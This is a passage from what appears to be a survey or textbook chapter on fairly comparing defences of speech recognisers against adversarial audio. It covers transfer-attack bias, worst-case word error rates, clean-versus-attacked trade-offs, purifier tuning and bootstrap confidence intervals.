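Nafez and colleagues say they left out error bars because of the cost of repeating the training. Without error bars, the 1.9-point advantage under imitation attacks could be due to chance. Resampling the test recordings would have given a rough margin of error without any new training. They had also trained second copies of some defended systems, with a different seed, to use as imitations. Testing those copies as targets would have shown how much results vary between training runs.

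The Polish results may also be slightly too favourable because Nafez and colleagues apparently tuned their settings on the test recordings instead of a separate set. They chose the weights in the training loss and the balance between the two gradients by comparing error rates in Polish, and the rates listed for the chosen settings are identical to those in the main results. This can't explain the main finding, since most of the alternatives differed by only a point or two and the large gains also appear in Portuguese and Arabic.

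The tests also leave out targeted attacks, which try to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. A defended recogniser that gets a quarter to a half of its words wrong under attack may or may not be easy to control in this way. In experiments by Olivier and colleagues, targeted attacks transferred well between separately trained wav2vec 2.0 models, so it would make sense to test whether they also transfer to a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 from its public parent.

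## Comparing defences fairly

In the last section, the ranking of two defences reversed when the attacker used a different surrogate. A table of defences can also mislead because of faults in the attack or the score, or because researchers put more work into some methods than others.

### Reusing the same adversarial audio

The easiest way to compare several defences is to attack one undefended model, save the recordings and play them to every system. This test is biased even though every system gets identical audio, because the perturbations are fitted to the undefended model. It favours whichever system differs most from that model, even if the difference doesn't make the system more robust.

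Olivier and Raj measured how large this effect can be on undefended models. They ran PGD at 25 dB on two CTC models, a Transformer and an LSTM, and tested the resulting recordings on an LSTM encoder-decoder with a clean WER of 5.0%. Its WER was 14.1% on the recordings made with the Transformer, but 121% on those made with the LSTM model, which shares its encoder. A tester with only the Transformer recordings would have judged the encoder-decoder fairly robust.

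In its main comparison, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests eight defences on the same set of recordings for each attack, all generated against the undefended Whisper-small. Under VMI-FGSM, the adversarially trained CE-AT had the lowest WER and WaveGuard had the second highest. Under the feature attack, the two swapped places. Both rankings are valid for an attacker who has only Whisper-small and doesn't know about the defence, but neither shows how the defences would rank under attacks designed for them.

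A fair comparison requires a new attack computed on each defended system within the same perturbation budget. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) say in *Speech Robust Bench*, a collection of tests for recognisers, that adversarial audio has to be computed separately for each model. They published most of their noisy and distorted recordings for reuse, but no adversarial ones.

Identical attack settings don't guarantee a fair test, because 50 steps may be enough for one system and too few for another. The tester should strengthen the attack on each system until its word error rate stops rising. Audio reused from an attack on another system can still have its own column, labelled as a transfer test.

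### The worst result for each recording

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on a defended recogniser, using 100 recordings of equal length. Each attack ruins a different half of the recordings and leaves the rest untouched.

| | WER, recordings 1–50 (%) | WER, recordings 51–100 (%) | WER, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Attack B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Worse attack for each recording | 100 | 100 | 100 |

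Now suppose both attacks ruin a second defended system's transcripts of the same 60 recordings. Its WER is 60% under either attack, so it looks worse than the first system in both columns. But an attacker who can choose the better attack for each recording raises the WER to 100% on the first system and only 60% on the second.

If attack $a$ causes $e_{i,a}$ errors in recording $i$, which has $N_i$ words, the worst-case WER is

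$$\frac{\sum_i \max_a e_{i,a}}{\sum_i N_i}.$$

The worst-case WER, which takes the worst result for each recording across all attacks, can never be lower than the WER of the strongest single attack. Nafez and colleagues scored eight transferred attacks separately, and took the worst result for each recording only within their adapted AutoAttack. For the Polish Whisper-Medium defended with TransferBreaker, the strongest attack gave a WER of 26.0% and the others gave 22.5% to 25.3%. If all eight damaged the same recordings, the worst case would be close to 26%, but if they damaged different ones it could be much higher. The averages can't distinguish these cases, but anyone with the saved transcripts could calculate the worst case without running another attack.

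The worst-case WER tends to rise with the number of attacks, so each defence needs equally thorough testing. This measure better suits an attacker with full access, who can try every attack and keep the best recording. An attacker who can't query the system has to choose without seeing the results, so the worst-case WER is an upper limit on what these attacks can achieve for them with one submission per recording.

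It makes sense to include the unaltered recording among the candidates, since an attacker can choose to change nothing. The attacked WER of a deterministic system then can't fall below its clean WER, as it did in some of the Mandarin results described earlier. Taking the maximum also favours looping transcripts, so the tester should report a version that caps each recording's WER at 100%.

### Weighing clean speech against attacked speech

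Most defences add some errors on ordinary speech. Here are two hypothetical defences:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean WER (%) | 10 | 20 |
| WER under attack (%) | 25 | 30 |
| Added by the attack (points) | 15 | 10 |
| Relative increase (%) | 150 | 50 |

Defence A has the lower WER under attack, but B looks better when measured by added errors or relative increase in WER. This is because B is already inaccurate without an attack. In the extreme case, a recogniser that always outputs nothing has a WER of 100% with or without an attack, so the attack adds no errors.

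To choose between defences, an owner can estimate the overall WER. If a share $q$ of the speech is under attack, this is

$$(1-q)\,\text{WER}_\text{clean} + q\,\text{WER}_\text{attacked}.$$

For A it is $10 + 15q$ and for B it is $20 + 10q$. A is lower for every possible $q$, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants fewer wrong words.

Shah and colleagues rank models under attack by added errors, which can favour a model that makes more errors overall. This happened in their Spanish tests of universal perturbations, which each work on many recordings. The perturbations added 10.0 percentage points to the WER of a small Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model and 13.7 points to that of Whisper large-v2, so the wav2vec model ranks as more robust. But its clean WER was 25.7%, against 5.8% for Whisper, so its WER under attack was still higher, at about 36% compared with about 20%.

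Sometimes a defence does trade accuracy on clean speech for robustness. In Polish, TransferBreaker raises Whisper-Medium's clean WER from 9.6% to 12.0% and lowers its WER under the public-model attack from 86.7% to 24.2%. The overall WER is the same with and without the defence when $q$, the share of recordings attacked, is about 3.7%. Below that share, the defence causes more errors than it prevents. An owner might still want the defence when attacks are rarer than this, because attackers may pick the recordings in which errors do the most harm.

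The measured effect of a defence on clean accuracy also depends on the baseline. In Polish, TransferBreaker's clean WER is 2.4 points higher than that of fine-tuning alone. Comparing it with the public Whisper-Medium, which has a clean WER of 15.3%, hides this loss. TransferBreaker's WER is 3.3 points lower than the public model's, but fine-tuning alone lowers it by 5.7 points.

### A purifier at its recommended settings

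Researchers usually know their own method far better than the ones they compare it with. Nafez and colleagues compared TransferBreaker with two forms of preprocessing, placed in front of a Whisper-Medium model with ordinary fine-tuning. One was the diffusion purifier from *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, at its recommended settings. The other was CleanUNet, a standard speech denoiser. The attack came from the public model. These are the WERs in per cent:

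| System | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| With CleanUNet | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| With purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

Nafez and colleagues conclude that the purifier's clean WER makes it impractical when most recordings are harmless. This conclusion is fair for the purifier as they used it, but it is weaker evidence about purification in general, because the recommended settings come from tests against targeted white-box attacks. The best setting for recovering the speaker's words after an untargeted attack may differ.

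A fairer test would tune the purifier on separate Polish and Portuguese recordings, trying several numbers of noising steps. The tester would need to fix the selection rule in advance, for example choosing the setting with the lowest WER under attack among those that add no more than three points to WER on clean speech. Nafez and colleagues did tune TransferBreaker, trying three values for each of three settings and three ways of scheduling the mixture of gradients.

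A fair comparison also requires adapting the recogniser to the purifier. The table pairs the purifier with a model fine-tuned on ordinary speech. Fine-tuning that model on purified recordings would probably recover some of the 16.9 points lost on clean Portuguese. Dompteur, which removes inaudible sounds, lost little accuracy once Eisenhofer and colleagues had trained it on filtered speech. CleanUNet might also benefit from fine-tuning on fresh attacks, as the denoiser of Joshi and colleagues did.

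A rough calculation shows how much retraining might change the result. In Portuguese, the attack adds 25.0 points to the purified system's clean WER. If retraining removed all of the increase in clean WER caused by purification, and the attack still added 25.0 points, the WER under attack would be 12.5 + 25.0 = 37.5%. That would beat standard adversarial training, at 42.9%, but would still be almost 16 points worse than TransferBreaker. Retraining might also reduce the errors added by the attack, so the WER could be even lower. Still, the calculation suggests that retraining is more likely to move the purifier ahead of standard adversarial training than ahead of TransferBreaker.

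Some other features of the test favour the preprocessing methods. The attacker ignored the purifier and the denoiser, and an attack computed through them would probably do more damage. TransferBreaker was also tested against the attack it was trained to resist. A fair comparison therefore needs new attacks computed for every row.

Giving each defence the same settings can also be unfair. Nafez and colleagues gave standard adversarial training the same settings as TransferBreaker, including training perturbations at 22 dB. That noise level may hinder standard training more, because all of its attacks target the current model, and standard training might do better with quieter perturbations. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials and be compared at its own best settings.

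Training time is easier to equalise. The longer run of standard training in the last section took about 23 hours, slightly more than TransferBreaker's 21, so that comparison was fair on training time. A full comparison would also count the computation needed for each transcription, because a purifier processes every recording, whereas TransferBreaker adds no work after training.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the defence

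Defences reported in separate papers usually also differ in base model, language and training data, and these differences can easily outweigh the effect of the defence. In the results of Nafez and colleagues, standard adversarial training gave MMS-1B a WER of 28.7% under attack in Polish, while TransferBreaker gave wav2vec 2.0 a WER of 32.7% in Portuguese. If these figures had come from separate papers, standard adversarial training would look like the better defence, although TransferBreaker's WER is 9 to 12 points lower when the model and language match.

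The effect of the amount of training data can be just as hard to separate from that of the language. Nafez and colleagues also trained Whisper-Medium with TransferBreaker on about 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, which they expanded fourfold with altered copies. WER under attack was 26.0% in Finnish and 34.6% in Vietnamese. The Finnish figure is close to the Polish one, which took about 30 hours of speech, but this doesn't show that the extra data hardly matters, because Finnish might be easier to defend or its test recordings might be clearer.

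Even two English test sets can favour different recognisers. Shah and colleagues found that most wav2vec models resisted attacks better on TED talks than on LibriSpeech, while Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary did better on LibriSpeech. On LibriSpeech, attacks also raised Whisper large-v2's WER significantly more for women than for men, so the mix of speakers can also affect a comparison.

Decoder settings should also match across systems. A limit on repeated phrases cuts off Whisper's loops, so if only one of two systems has this limit, its defence will look more effective than it is.

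In a controlled comparison, every defence starts from the same base model and uses the same fine-tuning recordings, decoder and text normalisation. The tester then repeats the comparison on a second model and language. When a defence requires a particular recogniser, as Dompteur does, the table also needs an undefended version of the same system, tested with equally strong attacks.

### Chance differences between test sets

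Another set of recordings would give slightly different error rates. The bootstrap estimates how much they would vary, using only the recordings at hand. From 500 recordings, the tester draws 500 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tester calculates the WER of this new set and repeats the procedure, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The tester needs only the saved error and word counts, so they don't have to attack or transcribe any recording again.

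Prescott and colleagues give such intervals for their codec tests. In one test, they put MP3 compression in front of Whisper and computed the attack through the compression, with a cap of 0.01. The WER on 500 recordings was 104.69% ± 17.20 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 122%. For the same attack on EnCodec, the WER was 11.15% ± 1.33 points.

A few looping transcripts probably explain the much wider interval for MP3. If a five-word recording gains 200 invented words, its WER is at least 4,000%. This adds about 8 points to the mean over 500 recordings and 40 points to the mean over 100. Bootstrap sets that include such a recording several times therefore have much higher WERs than sets without it.

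An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of recordings, so with 100 recordings instead of 500, the margins would be about 2.2 times as wide, or ±38 for MP3 and ±3 for EnCodec. The MP3 margin may be too narrow, because a set of 100 could by chance contain no loops, and the bootstrap only resamples recordings already in the set.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two defences differ. At the same cap of 0.01, DAC had a WER of 8.70 ± 1.16, so its interval just overlaps EnCodec's. But the margin for the difference between two independent results is $\sqrt{1.33^2 + 1.16^2}$, or about 1.8 points. The measured difference of 2.45 points exceeds this margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 recordings, the margin would be 3.9 points, and chance could explain the difference.

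A paired comparison is usually more precise. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, explain that both systems should be scored on the same bootstrap sets:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\sum_i (e_i^B - e_i^A)}{\sum_i N_i},$$

where $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ are the errors that systems A and B make in recording $i$. Fast or mumbled speech tends to cause errors in both systems, and subtracting removes much of this shared variation. If the errors under EnCodec and DAC had a correlation of 0.8, the margin for their difference would fall from 1.8 to 0.8 points with 500 recordings, and from 3.9 to 1.8 with 100. Pairing works with fresh attacks too, as long as both start from the same original recordings. *SpliceOut* (2021), a paper on training recognisers with altered audio, uses another paired test from the standard scoring toolkit of the US National Institute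 of Standards and Technology.

Twenty clips from one speaker also contain less information than 20 from different people, because a recogniser that transcribes someone's accent poorly probably makes extra errors in all of that person's clips. Liu and Peng therefore resample whole speakers or conversations. In their simulation with groups of 30 strongly related recordings, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true difference only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for their version. On real recordings of meetings, resampling by speaker roughly doubled the width of the interval. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates the groups instead of taking them as given.

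This matters for attack studies because LibriSpeech's clean test set has only 40 speakers. Prescott and colleagues spread their 500 recordings evenly across speakers, about 12 each, but resampled individual recordings, so their intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

Many of the attacks in earlier sections used only 100 recordings, because attacking each one takes so long. That sample is large enough to detect big differences. For example, Olivier and Raj's targeted attack succeeded on 66 of 100 recordings with one LSTM model and 91 of 100 with another, a gap of 25 points with a margin of error of about 11. But 100 recordings are rarely enough to separate defences that are one or two points apart. Even an attack that succeeds on all 100 could have a true success rate of 97%. These estimates of uncertainty also leave out variation between training runs, which a tester can measure only by training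 each defence more than once.

### Shared tools and benchmarks

Shared software removes some of the accidental differences between papers. With their 2022 comparison, Olivier and Raj released robust_speech, a package of ready-made attacks for recognisers in the SpeechBrain toolkit. In their own tests, they fixed the number of steps for each attack, used LibriSpeech throughout and chose the target sentence closest in length to the true transcript. They ran the slowest attacks on only 100 recordings. The choice of attack still mattered with everything else fixed, as the conflicting rankings from PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack showed earlier, and Olivier and Raj advise testing new models with several attacks.

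*Speech Robust Bench* covers far more kinds of difficult audio, with 114 types of perturbation that include echoes, background noise, pitch changes and two attacks. It fixes the test recordings, the severity levels and the score. One attack is PGD on each recording, and the other looks for a single perturbation that works on many. Both run at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. The broad coverage revealed that models with good results on noise were often mediocre under attack. (Armory, described earlier, also offers ready-made attacks and test scenarios.)

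A consistent benchmark can still use an attack that is too weak. In Shah and colleagues' English results, PGD raised the WER of the large wav2vec 2.0 model by only 31.1 points, the smallest increase among the main models, and they conclude that wav2vec models are the most robust to attack. But in Olivier and Raj's tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack always reached its target on a large wav2vec 2.0 model, so PGD may have missed more damaging perturbations.

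The newer studies use broader lists of attacks. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares six attacks on eight defences and gives each iterative attack 50 steps. Nafez and colleagues compare eight attack algorithms at a fixed SNR. Either list would be a good starting point for testing a new defence against transferred audio.

A fixed list of attacks cannot replace an attack designed for the defence, because the listed attacks rely on assumptions that a new defence can break. PGD, for example, needs useful gradients, so Prescott and colleagues had to build a smooth imitation of the neural codecs to attack them properly. That imitation wouldn't help against a detector, which needs a different attack. Developers can also train against a public list, which carries the same risk as training only on public-model attacks.

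Developers should therefore run the shared list first to catch obvious weaknesses, then spend at least as much effort on an attack that uses every detail of their defence. They can also release the defended model for others to attack. A benchmark could record the highest WER anyone has achieved on each system within the agreed budget, and update the ranking whenever someone finds a stronger attack.
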